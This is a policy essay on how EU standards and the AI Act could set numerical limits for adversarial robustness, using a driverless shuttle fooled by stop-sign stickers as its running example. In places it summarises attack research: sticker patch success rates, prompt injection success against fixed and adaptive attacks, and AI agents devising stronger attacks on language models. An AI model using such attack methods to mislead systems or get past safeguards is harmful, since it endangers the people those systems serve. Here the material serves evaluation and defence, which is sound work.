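A budget of 8/255 per colour value cannot be applied to text. Testers of language systems change characters, words or whole sentences, as Tamponi and colleagues note, and the size of the change is a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Deleting "not" from a medical note changes only one word, but a good system should then change its answer. In a table of loan applications, an attacker might be able to overstate income but not alter a date of birth that the bank checks against a passport. A sensible budget for that table would list which fields the attacker can change and by how much.

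A standard can't set one perturbation limit (ε) for all kinds of data, or even for all images, because faint pixel changes and stickers need different measures. But a committee could publish a separate limit for each kind of data alongside any acceptance threshold.

### Attacks that improve and tests that leak

New attacks have often overturned good robustness results. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts that Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a single conference and found that seven appeared robust only because they hid information that standard attacks rely on. Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more with attacks tailored to each. AI agents now speed this work up. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can break published image defences, the best agent had a success rate of 21%. *Claudini* (2026) described agents that invented language-model attacks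 stronger than all of the more than 30 existing methods compared.

Standards move more slowly. According to its entry, CEN's draft on AI cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, was due to go out for comment on 27 August 2025. It went out on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late.

However, some parts of an acceptance criterion go out of date faster than others. A list of attacks can be outdated within months. The share of attacked approaches on which a shuttle may run a stop sign depends on the harm at the junction, and a more effective adversarial sticker doesn't make that harm more acceptable. Improving attacks therefore justify leaving the attack list out of a standard that is slow to revise, but they don't justify omitting the limit.

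A related worry is that developers will tune their systems to a published test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) illustrates how much a fixed test can miss. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model reads. Averaged across the defences tested on one model, the highest attack success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with attacks adapted to the defence. Under a hypothetical limit of 25%, the average defence would pass the fixed test and fail the adaptive one.

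Adapted attacks don't always succeed more often than standard ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a defence called Progent let through 4.2% of standard attacks and 2.6% of attacks adapted to it. The adapted attack was weaker, and a real attacker could use the standard one instead, so 4.2% is the safer number to quote.

Keeping the limit secret would not help with any of this. Developers tune to known images and attacks, and testers can counter that with new images and adapted attacks, as in the specimen criterion earlier, even if the limit is public.

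### Who may decide what risk is acceptable

Setting a threshold means deciding how much harm is tolerable, and a committee of AI specialists has no obvious right to decide that for roads, hospitals and banks together. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that European standardisation usually avoids hard questions of value, and they expect the AI Act standards to do the same. The committee's make-up is also disputed. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant questioned the Commission in January 2025 about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about the range of experts on JTC 21, the joint committee writing these standards.

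This is the hardest objection to answer, because it would hold even if the science were settled. But if the standard leaves the number out, the company that sells the shuttle makes the decision instead, and that company has no better claim to decide for everyone at the junction and has money at stake. The objection is therefore a reason to give the decision to a body with authority over road safety rather than leave the limit blank.

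### What a number would add

One argument for numerical thresholds is that they would make systems easier to compare. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that without standards, every provider has to invent its own proof that a system is good enough, and assessors can hardly compare one case with another. But most of the gain in comparability would come from a shared test method. If two shuttle makers run the same attacks and count failures in the same way, a buyer can compare a 2% failure rate with a 6% one without any official limit.

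Legal certainty depends more on the limit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which sets out what the AI Act standards must contain, includes legal certainty among its aims. At present a shuttle maker could set a limit of 25%, document its reasons, pass its own test and still face an authority that considers 25% too high to be an "appropriate level" of robustness. Bisconti and Galisai warn that litigation risk rises when a standard is vague about which legal duties its clauses satisfy. A clause that does not specify the level seems likely to have a similar effect.

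A published number also protects against self-serving limits. The AI Act's open wording gives organisations useful flexibility, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that organisations may make misguided choices that lead to harm. For example, the shuttle developers measured 22% in trials and then set their limit at 25%. But a published minimum can also become a target. A company that could reach 0.5% may stop work at 1% if the standard requires nothing better.

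Assessors need requirements to judge a product against. ISO/IEC's *FprEN ISO 17007* (2025), guidance for people who write standards for use in conformity assessment, distinguishes requirements for the product from methods for testing it. For adversarial robustness, assessors have plenty of methods but few requirements that set a definite level. They can check that a provider met its own 25% threshold and gave reasons for it, but they have to find grounds outside the standard to reject the threshold itself.

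The Commission wants AI Act standards to include "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. In its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre calls for precise and verifiable requirements, but accepts that standards may be unable to set accuracy thresholds or specify how to measure robustness for every high-risk system. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for standards to be both general and context-sensitive in this way. It is feasible if separate documents cover the general requirements and the context-specific ones, as most of the proposed compromises would have them do.

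### A required method, with or without a floor

The smallest step would be to make the measure and test procedure compulsory and let the provider set the limit. Results would become comparable, and the committee would not have to judge risk in fields it doesn't know. But the provider could still choose a limit that is easy to meet, and the assessor would have little basis for rejecting it.

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) proposes automated compliance checks for generative AI in which the provider declares and justifies a robustness threshold. The software compares the test result with that threshold and checks the threshold against a floor based on the state of the art. The floor helps because a provider can no longer declare a 25% failure rate if competent rivals reach 5%. But it reflects what rivals can do, which may not be safe. If the best sign detectors on the market miss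 10% of stickered signs, a shuttle that misses 10% would meet the floor and still be dangerous at the junction.

### Graded levels

A committee could instead publish several numbers and let others choose among them, much as IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For example, a hypothetical Grade A might allow an attack to succeed on 10% of approaches, Grade B on 1% and Grade C on 0.1%. A transport authority could require Grade C for shuttles with passengers, while a warehouse could accept Grade A for a slow cart. Assessors would have a definite limit, and the AI committee would not decide which grade a junction needs.

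However, a provider that picks its own grade can still choose a self-serving limit. Stricter grades also take more testing to verify. Even if the attack never succeeds, a tester needs 29 independent approaches to show Grade A with 95% confidence, 299 for Grade B and 2,995 for Grade C. A grade a hundred times stricter than C would need about 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with ISO/IEC's rule that a test be reasonably short. A system that earns Grade C against this year's stickers may earn only Grade A against next year's, so a grade needs to come with a date and a list of attacks.

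### Sector profiles

In their February 2026 white paper, Bisconti and Galisai propose putting the numbers in a separate profile for each sector. Horizontal standards, which apply to AI in every sector, would contain process duties, families of test methods and rules for recording evidence. The sector profiles would add operating conditions and thresholds. The horizontal standard would need what they call hooks, places where a profile can insert its own target. For example, a hook might read "the attack success rate shall not exceed the value in the applicable profile", and a shuttle profile would supply the 1% limit.

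Their worked example is a hospital system that helps decide which patients to treat first. Its profile would set a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients the system finds) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) for stated rates of illness. A rail profile could use the same basic tests with different limits. This fits existing ISO/IEC practice, which requires a separate document for a test method that suits several types of product, and each product standard then cites that document.

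Tamponi and colleagues propose a similar structure with more provisions for keeping it current. Horizontal standards would set out shared principles and terms, and domain standards would list the disturbances relevant to each field, with their causes and remedies. The European standards organisations would also run a continually updated repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, to which providers could add methods and experience. The repository would point providers to suitable regulatory sandboxes, supervised environments for testing systems in realistic conditions.

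The two proposals differ on who supplies the limit. The white paper puts it in the profile, while Tamponi and colleagues want standards that help providers select one. Their repository would be updated as new attacks appear, but providers' contributions would be informative only, and the JRC notes that documents containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. Tamponi and colleagues also doubted that the planned ISO/IEC 24029-3 would be specific enough. The draft that appeared the following month supports that doubt, since it requires thresholds to be set but gives no values.

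Profiles are the best answer to the problem of context, and they move the decision to people who know the sector. But they take years to negotiate, and nobody is obliged to start. Under the Commission's request, the AI Act standards "may" include specifications for particular sectors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even narrower standards will settle questions of acceptable risk, but they mean documents on technical tasks such as computer vision. Unlike a shuttle profile, a computer vision document would have the same difficulty as a horizontal standard, because it would apply to both a shuttle and a melanoma detector.

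### A dated annex

The attack list and the budgets go out of date fastest, so they could go in a dated annex that a small group updates every year, while the limit stays in the main text. Developers claiming conformity would name the edition they used, and a shuttle that passed under the 2026 list might have to pass again under the 2027 one. New attacks each year would also make it harder to tune a system to the test, though a developer could still tune to the current list.

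The law may slow this down. If a standard cites a dated edition of the list, only that edition applies, and it becomes outdated as before. If it cites the list without a date, the latest edition applies, but the Commission wants references in harmonised standards to be clear and specific, and it assesses each standard before citing it in the Official Journal. A list that changes every year may not fit that process. ISO and IEC do publish Technical Specifications for subjects still under technical development, and these can contain requirements. But they also permit competing Technical Specifications on the same subject, so two shuttle makers could follow different lists.

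For the shuttle, the most promising combination is a common test method, a road-transport profile that sets the limit, and a dated list of attacks. No such profile is in place. Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release where thresholds are unknown, in which the provider expands use gradually and watches for early signs of harm. This approach works better for accidents than for attacks, because six months without an incident on one route may mean that the sign detector resists stickers or only that nobody has tried one.

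## Deciding who sets the criterion

Until a road-transport profile exists, someone has to choose the shuttle's limit on missed stop signs, and someone else should be able to reject that limit. The candidates are the provider, the customer, an independent assessor, a sector regulator, a standards committee and the legislature. None of them both understands the system well and has the right to decide for everyone at the junction.

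### Six candidates

The provider knows the system best. Its engineers know how the sign detector works, which stickers they tried and how often each one hid the sign. But the provider also has the strongest reason to choose a lenient limit, because a strict one costs it money and delays the launch. For many systems under the EU AI Act, the provider sets the limit first, and authorities can overrule it only after the product is on sale.

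The customer, a transport company that runs the shuttle (a "deployer" in the Act's terms), knows which junctions are busy and how often people put stickers on the signs. It can set a criterion through the contract, for example by refusing to buy a shuttle that misses more than 1% of stickered signs. The contract can be stricter than the law but cannot relax it. However, the company wants a cheap service as well as a safe one, and the other people at the junction have no say in the contract.

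An independent assessor has seen other companies' products and can recognise an unusually lax limit. However, assessors normally check a product against a criterion that someone else wrote. The provider often pays the assessor and may be able to hire a different one next time. In the EU, the national authority that designates an assessor can withdraw the designation.

A sector regulator, such as a vehicle approval authority, knows the accident record in its field and can refuse to approve a product. It probably knows less about adversarial attacks than the provider does. The public is likely to blame it more for an accident than for a delay, which may make it cautious. Courts can overturn its decisions, and lawmakers can change its powers.

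A standards committee knows test methods but not the junction, and it has a weak mandate to decide for the people there. Its members often work for companies that will have to follow the standard. The European Commission can object to a committee's standards, and has done so over acceptable risk. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) describe a 2010 dispute over EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. EU law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The standard treated this as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows a manufacturer to weigh the cost of a safeguard against its benefit. The Commission rejected that reading.

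Legislatures have the best claim to decide for everyone, and they set some numerical safety limits, such as the maximum blood alcohol level for drivers. But they revise laws slowly and know little about attacks on neural networks. In the AI Act, EU lawmakers chose general wording and left others to turn it into numbers.

### What Articles 15 and 9 require

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness but does not quantify it (European Commission, *Article 15*). The explanatory Recital 74 ties this level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", but gives no number either (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*).

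Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses the article partly to inform that work. A benchmark would help a provider measure its system, but the Commission has no duty to set a pass mark. It is also unclear whether the benchmarks must cover attacks, because the passage on benchmarks mentions accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics" but not cybersecurity, the heading under which the article later addresses adversarial examples.

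Article 9, on risk management, comes closer to requiring an acceptance criterion. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Act therefore requires a measure and a limit before the test, but it does not explicitly require a perturbation budget or a level of statistical confidence. "Prior defined" also leaves room for developers to base the limit on their own early trials, as the shuttle's developers did.

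The same article requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The two judgements can differ. Suppose stickers, dirt, glare and overhanging branches each make a vehicle run a stop sign on one approach in 10,000. If the limit is two in 10,000 for each hazard and three in 10,000 overall, every hazard passes but the vehicle fails, because the total is about four. (These figures are invented.)

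The Act doesn't specify who makes the judgement. Article 9 places the duty on providers, so they have to make it first. They cannot avoid it by calling an attack misuse, because Article 9 covers foreseeable risks that arise when people use the system as intended, as passengers do when they ride a shuttle past a stickered sign.

Article 9 also requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised similar wording in the draft Act, "as far as possible", arguing that such an open-ended duty encourages companies to stop wherever it suits them. They preferred a reasonableness test that openly weighs costs and benefits, with guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected. The final wording has much the same weakness for adversarial robustness. Training a network on adversarial examples is technically feasible, but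 it often makes the network less accurate on ordinary images, and the Act does not explain how to weigh robustness against accuracy.

### Which products, and from when

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties but did not change the wording of Articles 9 and 15. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Both dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are still missing.

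Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices, but not to those in Section B, which includes road vehicles and aircraft. The European Union expects the laws for Section B products to adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". The shuttle's maker therefore has to satisfy the vehicle rules and the authority that approves vehicles, and the AI Act is mainly a guide to what those rules may later contain.

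The amendment also moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

| Example | Part of the Act | How Articles 9 and 15 apply | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Annex III | Directly, from 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Remote face recognition | Annex III, biometrics | Directly, from 2 December 2027 | The provider or an outside assessor |
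| Software that detects melanoma | Annex I, Section A | Directly, from 2 August 2028 | Usually an outside assessor, under medical device law |
| Driverless warehouse cart | Annex I, Section B | Through the machinery rules | Depends on the machinery rules |
| Shuttle on public roads | Annex I, Section B | Through future vehicle rules | Vehicle approval authority |

If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore launch a face recognition system in November 2027 without testing it against attacks and still be selling it to private buyers in 2032, when attacks will probably be much stronger. A customer who wants better protection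 has to ask for it in the contract.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this itself. A company that sells hiring software, for example, chooses the threshold, runs the test and signs the declaration that the software passed. Self-assessment creates a written record that the company is answerable for, but nobody else reviews the threshold before the product goes on sale.

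A notified body is an outside assessor that a national authority has designated for this work. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require one. For Section A products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. If a notified body considers the melanoma software's threshold too lax, it can refuse a certificate, and the manufacturer then can't sell the software on that basis.

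The lack of standards may lead to more outside checks of this kind. Some product laws let a manufacturer forgo an outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer has that option only if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers quality management. If the others are still missing in August 2028, these manufacturers will need an outside assessor.

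Designation doesn't prove that an assessor knows how to test a system against attacks. Authorities will designate notified bodies using a list of codes for types of product and technology. The list has a code for systems that process images and video but none for adversarial testing. A manufacturer or customer should ask which attacks the assessor has carried out and whether it can adapt them to a new defence.

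A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. Because Article 15 treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter, a provider might use this route for them too. Anyone reviewing such a declaration should check that it covers attacks on the model's inputs, and not only conventional matters such as passwords and software updates.

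### Market surveillance

Market surveillance authorities check products that are already on sale. They can demand documents, investigate and order a company to fix or withdraw a product. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that their powers under the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. The duties in Articles 9 and 15 haven't started, so the authorities can't enforce them yet. For some systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company, the Commission's AI Office does this job instead of the national authorities.

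These authorities have no stake in the sale, so they may be the first outsiders to question a self-assessed threshold. By then the public has been exposed to the system, and an authority with limited staff will probably investigate only after a complaint or an accident. To defend its threshold then, a provider needs a dated record of its reasons, written before it knew how the system would perform.

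### Common specifications

If the standards don't arrive, the Commission can write its own technical rules, known as common specifications, under *Article 41* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). It must first have asked for a standard, and the request must have failed, for example because the standards bodies missed the deadline. The EU's Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period.

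The standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025, so that condition is easy to show. The remaining condition is harder to meet for cybersecurity than for robustness, because the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, has already gone out for comment, while no new draft is listed for robustness.

A common specification could contain the missing threshold, and it would carry more weight than a harmonised standard because a provider that doesn't follow it must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the specification limited a named attack to a 1% success rate, a provider whose system failed against that attack 2% of the time would struggle to do so. A single limit for all high-risk systems would still face the objections discussed earlier, so the Commission would need to set separate limits for particular uses.

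The Commission's 1% limit might not last, either. Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, the Commission must repeal the overlapping parts of its specification. If the new standard only required setting a threshold, without specifying one, the limit would disappear.

### prEN 18228: a process for choosing the limit

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft went out for comment in May 2026, so the details may still change.

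The contents list gives the order of work. Under "Management responsibilities", the provider sets a policy for establishing its criteria, which suggests that senior managers are accountable for them. It then establishes criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and writes a risk management plan. Risk analysis, evaluation, testing and risk control follow. Near the end, the provider evaluates the overall residual risk and reviews the whole process. It continues to collect information once the system is on sale.

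The criteria come before the testing in this order, as they should, but one heading refers to "establishing and updating" them, so a provider can change them later. A change is reasonable if a new attack appears or the shuttle moves to a busier route, but much less reasonable if the only new information is that the system failed. An assessor should therefore ask for every dated version of the criteria.

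VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), from a German engineering association that sells consulting on the subject, describes how the standard ranks risk controls. Safe design comes first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. For the shuttle, safe design might mean a route without dangerous junctions, and a protective measure would be the map of permanent signs. Asking the operator's staff to inspect the signs every morning would belong to the last category. If the overall residual risk is still unacceptable after these controls, the provider may not sell the system.

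Evidence is used in this process to show that the system meets the limit and to justify the limit itself. For the second use, the draft has an annex on "objective evidence in relation to the establishment of risk acceptability criteria", which is informative and only a page long. CEN-CENELEC defines objective evidence broadly, as data that support the existence or truth of something. For the shuttle, useful evidence would include the number of vehicles that cross each junction, the injuries that result when a driver runs the sign, and how often people tamper with signs in that town.

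The draft also tells providers to take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, which it defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. This may be a sensible guide to which defences a provider should have, but it is a risky guide to which attacks to expect, because attackers can use newly published methods.

### How frontier AI developers set their own bar

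The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have more freedom than most providers to set their own criteria. Many publish a safety framework, a policy for identifying catastrophic risks from their models and keeping those risks at an acceptable level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

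All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A promise that a model's safeguards will "robustly" resist attack has the same problem if the company hasn't defined "robustly" beforehand, because no test result would clearly break the promise.

Stelling and colleagues recommend that a company first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and then pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection. To take an invented example, if a model becomes able to give real help with a cyberattack, attempts to get around its safeguards must succeed less than 1% of the time in a specified test. A company that states no limit still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily tell what that level is.

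Many frameworks also do not make clear who has the final say or a veto, and they use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one relaxes its safeguards, the others can do the same without breaking their commitments.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and actual practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the gap is avoidable. The scores date from December 2025, and companies often revise their frameworks. Some earlier revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification, so a newer version is not necessarily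 more precise.

The law has begun to hold companies to these policies. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines may encourage vague commitments, because it is easier to prove that a company exceeded a promised 1% limit than that its safeguards were not "robust".

### Aviation: agreeing the criterion in advance

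Aviation has a different arrangement, which the European Union has left in place. Future aviation rules must take the AI Act's requirements into account without interfering with the sector's existing authorities and certification procedures.

In the EU, a company that wants to certify a new type of aircraft proposes a certification programme, a plan for showing that the design meets each requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to accept the programme before the company formally demonstrates compliance. If the aircraft has a novel feature that the existing specifications don't adequately cover, EASA prescribes special conditions.

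Suppose a manufacturer wanted to use a neural network to recognise runways, and someone could fool it with markings on the ground. The manufacturer would propose the attacks to test and the failure rate to allow. EASA could accept the proposal, demand a stricter one or write a special condition. The manufacturer would still supply most of the technical knowledge, but it couldn't choose a lenient limit alone, and it would learn of any disagreement before paying for the formal test.

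This takes time and expert staff, so it suits a small number of aircraft programmes better than thousands of hiring tools. The authority also has to be able to check what it accepts. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. After two crashes killed 346 people, congressional investigators criticised the agency for delegating too much. A vehicle authority's acceptance of the shuttle's criterion would add little protection if nobody there understood adversarial attacks.

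### A division of labour

The aviation arrangement is the better model for the shuttle because there are few such vehicles, a failure can kill people, and an authority has to approve the vehicle anyway. The work could be divided as follows.

| Task | Who signs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the route, the traffic and the likely harm from a missed sign | Operator | Before the provider proposes a limit |
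| Propose the full acceptance criterion, with evidence for the limit | Provider's senior management | Before developers see any results under attack |
| Accept the criterion or send it back | Vehicle approval authority | Before the formal test |
| Run the test and report the result | Independent tester | Straight after the test |
| Review the test and the assurance argument | Independent assessor | Before the shuttle carries passengers |
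| Decide whether to reopen the criterion | Vehicle approval authority | After a new attack, a design change or an incident, and at least once a year |

The provider writes the proposal because nobody else knows enough about the system. If the provider's developers have already attacked the sign detector, the provider should disclose the results with the proposal, so that the authority can see whether the proposed limit is based on the harm at the junction or on those results. The tester reports the result but may not adjust the limit. If the shuttle narrowly fails, the provider can improve it and test again with new stickers, or ask the authority to reconsider the limit on grounds other than the failure.

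Many products have no authority that will accept a criterion in advance. For self-assessed software, the customer is usually the best substitute. The customer can write the criterion into the contract before the test and hire its own assessor, which removes the provider's influence over who reviews the work. If a small customer lacks the bargaining power to do this, the provider can at least give the proposed limit to an outside reviewer before testing and publish the reviewer's objections with the result.

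## Choosing what to measure and how strong an attack to assume

Anyone proposing a limit for the shuttle must first decide what to count. "No more than 1%" could mean 1% of video frames, 1% of approaches to a junction or 1% of sticker designs, which are very different levels of safety. A 1% limit is also easy to meet when the sticker is the size of a coin and perhaps impossible when it covers half the sign.

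### Five measures

In the formulas below, *x* is an input, *y* is the right answer, *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and *x′* is an altered version of the input.

Robust accuracy at a fixed budget, written RA(ε) below, is the usual measure in image research. Its weakness is that it covers only one strength of attack. Two sign detectors might both score 63% at a budget of 8/255, while at 10/255 one scores 60% and the other 20%. (These figures are invented.)

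Attack success rate within *k* attempts accounts for an attacker's persistence by counting an input as lost if any of the *k* attempts works. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works on 1% of attempts therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. This measure suits online services, where an attacker can keep trying, but it understates the risk if *k* is smaller than the number of attempts a real attacker can make. Someone with a copy of the shuttle's network can try a million sticker designs at home and put up only the best one, so a test limited to ten attempts would not reflect what that attacker can do.

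The smallest successful perturbation turns the problem around and measures how much the attacker has to change:

$$r(x) = \min \{ \|x' - x\| : f(x') \ne y \}$$

For the shuttle, *r* could be the area of the smallest sticker that hides the sign. Measuring *r* for each input gives robust accuracy at every budget, because RA(ε) is the share of inputs whose *r* is larger than ε. But the true minimum is hard to find, and the methods that ETSI describes only approximate it. A weak search finds a larger sticker than necessary and makes the system look safer than it is. An average or median *r* also obscures the signs that are easiest to attack, which a sensible attacker would choose.

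A certified radius is a distance within which somebody has proved that the answer cannot change:

$$f(x') = f(x) \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le R(x)$$

When the model's original answer is right, the true *r* lies somewhere between the certified radius and the smallest alteration that an attack has found. One way to get a certificate for a large network is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If a share *p* of the noisy copies gives that answer and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

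$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. In practice, testers use a cautious estimate of *p* from a sample, so the certificate holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.58, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. It is measured in ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the sign fills 64 by 64 pixels and a sticker changes every colour value in a tenth of them by 0.5, about 1,230 values change and the distance is about 17.5, or 30 times the radius. The certificate would be valid but would not cover stickers like this one. The software that produces proofs can also be wrong. Talluri (2026) notes in *AUTO-ART* that a test suite called SoundnessBench revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

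The last measure, the probability of violation, assumes that inputs vary at random according to a stated distribution *D*:

$$V(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim D}[f(x') \ne y]$$

A system can score very well on this measure with no resistance to attack, as the earlier example of one harmful sticker pattern in a million showed. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinary image classifier on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For images it had classified correctly, its answer stayed correct under 97.64% of random changes of up to about 8/255 per colour value. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 0%. Training on randomly altered images raised the first figure to 99.12% but left robust accuracy at 0%, so a developer could improve this measure without making the system any more resistant to attack. Training on adversarial examples raised both figures, to 99.63% and 46.34%, but lowered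 accuracy on clean images from 94.85% to 83.83%.

| Measure | Work needed | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | A strong attack on every test input | Comparing versions of a model at an agreed budget |
| Attack success rate within *k* attempts | Up to *k* attempts per input; on a real vehicle, each is a drive | Whole systems, and services that an attacker can query repeatedly |
| Smallest successful perturbation | A search on every input, usually longer than an attack at one budget | Finding out how close a system is to failing |
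| Certified radius | A proof, or many noisy copies, for every input | Small alterations that a formula can describe exactly |
| Probability of violation | Many random samples but no attack | Accidents and natural variation |

For a deliberate attack on the shuttle, the attack success rate is the best main measure, because testers can measure it over whole approaches to a junction. The size of the smallest sticker that succeeds is a useful second measure.

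### Starting from what an attacker can do

The attack budget used in a test should reflect what a real attacker could do. The contents list of DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German specification on AI robustness from 2020, puts threat model analysis first, then likelihood and impact, then robustness evaluation. This is the right order, because testers who begin with the evaluation tend to adopt whatever budget their software offers.

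An evaluator should first establish where the attacker can change the input. Somebody on the pavement can reach the sign but not the camera's data, whereas somebody who has broken into the shuttle's computer can change every pixel. The second attacker has no reason to make subtle changes, since a blank image would hide the sign just as well. The evaluator should then identify what limits the attacker and set the attack budget in the units of that limit. Examples are how large a sticker can be before staff notice it, the colours a printer can produce, or the number of queries a service allows before it blocks an account.

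Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) did this for road signs in *REAP*. They collected more than 14,000 signs in real street photographs and digitally added stickers, sized in inches and adjusted to match each sign's angle and lighting. On a 36-inch stop sign, the three sticker sizes would cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of the face. The attacker knew the detector and designed one sticker for each type of sign. The table gives the attack success rate against one detector, Faster R-CNN, with and without training on adversarial stickers, averaged over the types of sign.

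| Sticker | Share of a 36-inch stop sign | Ordinary detector | Defended detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 inches | 9% | 39.2% | 5.1% |
| 10 by 20 inches | 19% | 56.1% | 23.5% |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 37% | 82.0% | 53.6% |

If the limit is 10%, the defended detector passes with the smallest sticker but fails badly with one twice the size. The choice of attack budget decides the result here, so it needs evidence as good as the evidence for the limit.

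The attacker's preparation also matters. When Hingun and colleagues designed a separate sticker for each photograph, the attack's success rate against the defended detector rose from 5.1% to 16.0%. The shuttle's attacker falls between the two cases, because he can study one sign at leisure but his sticker has to work from every distance as the shuttle approaches.

A single budget isn't enough when attackers can alter inputs in several quite different ways. Talluri reports that, across several kinds of alteration, the worst-case robustness of leading image models is 23.5 percentage points below their average robustness. An attacker will use whichever kind works, so the worst case is the one to report.

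### The 8/255 convention

Much of the published research uses a budget that limits how far each colour value can change, which has little to do with stickers. On CIFAR-10 the limit is usually 8/255, or about 3% of the scale, so a mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. In the dataset's 32-by-32-pixel photographs, this usually looks like faint speckle. For ImageNet's larger photographs the limit is usually 4/255, which Reznik and colleagues still used in November 2026.

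The convention helps researchers see whether defences are improving, because hundreds of models have scores at the same budget. The budget is also reasonable for an attacker who uploads a doctored picture to a website and doesn't want people to notice the changes.

The 8/255 convention is too strict in one way and too loose in another to describe a sticker on a sign. A sticker can turn a white patch black, a change of 255 steps where the convention allows 8. But the convention also lets the attacker alter the whole image, including the sky and the road, which a sticker on a sign can't reach. Neither attacker is strictly stronger than the other, so a score at 8/255, whether good or bad, doesn't establish whether a sticker would work.

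Limiting the number of altered pixels comes a little closer to modeling a sticker. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attacks defended CIFAR-10 models by changing at most 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, by any amount. However, those pixels can be scattered across the image, while a sticker is a single patch that must still work after printing, in sunlight and when filmed by a moving camera.

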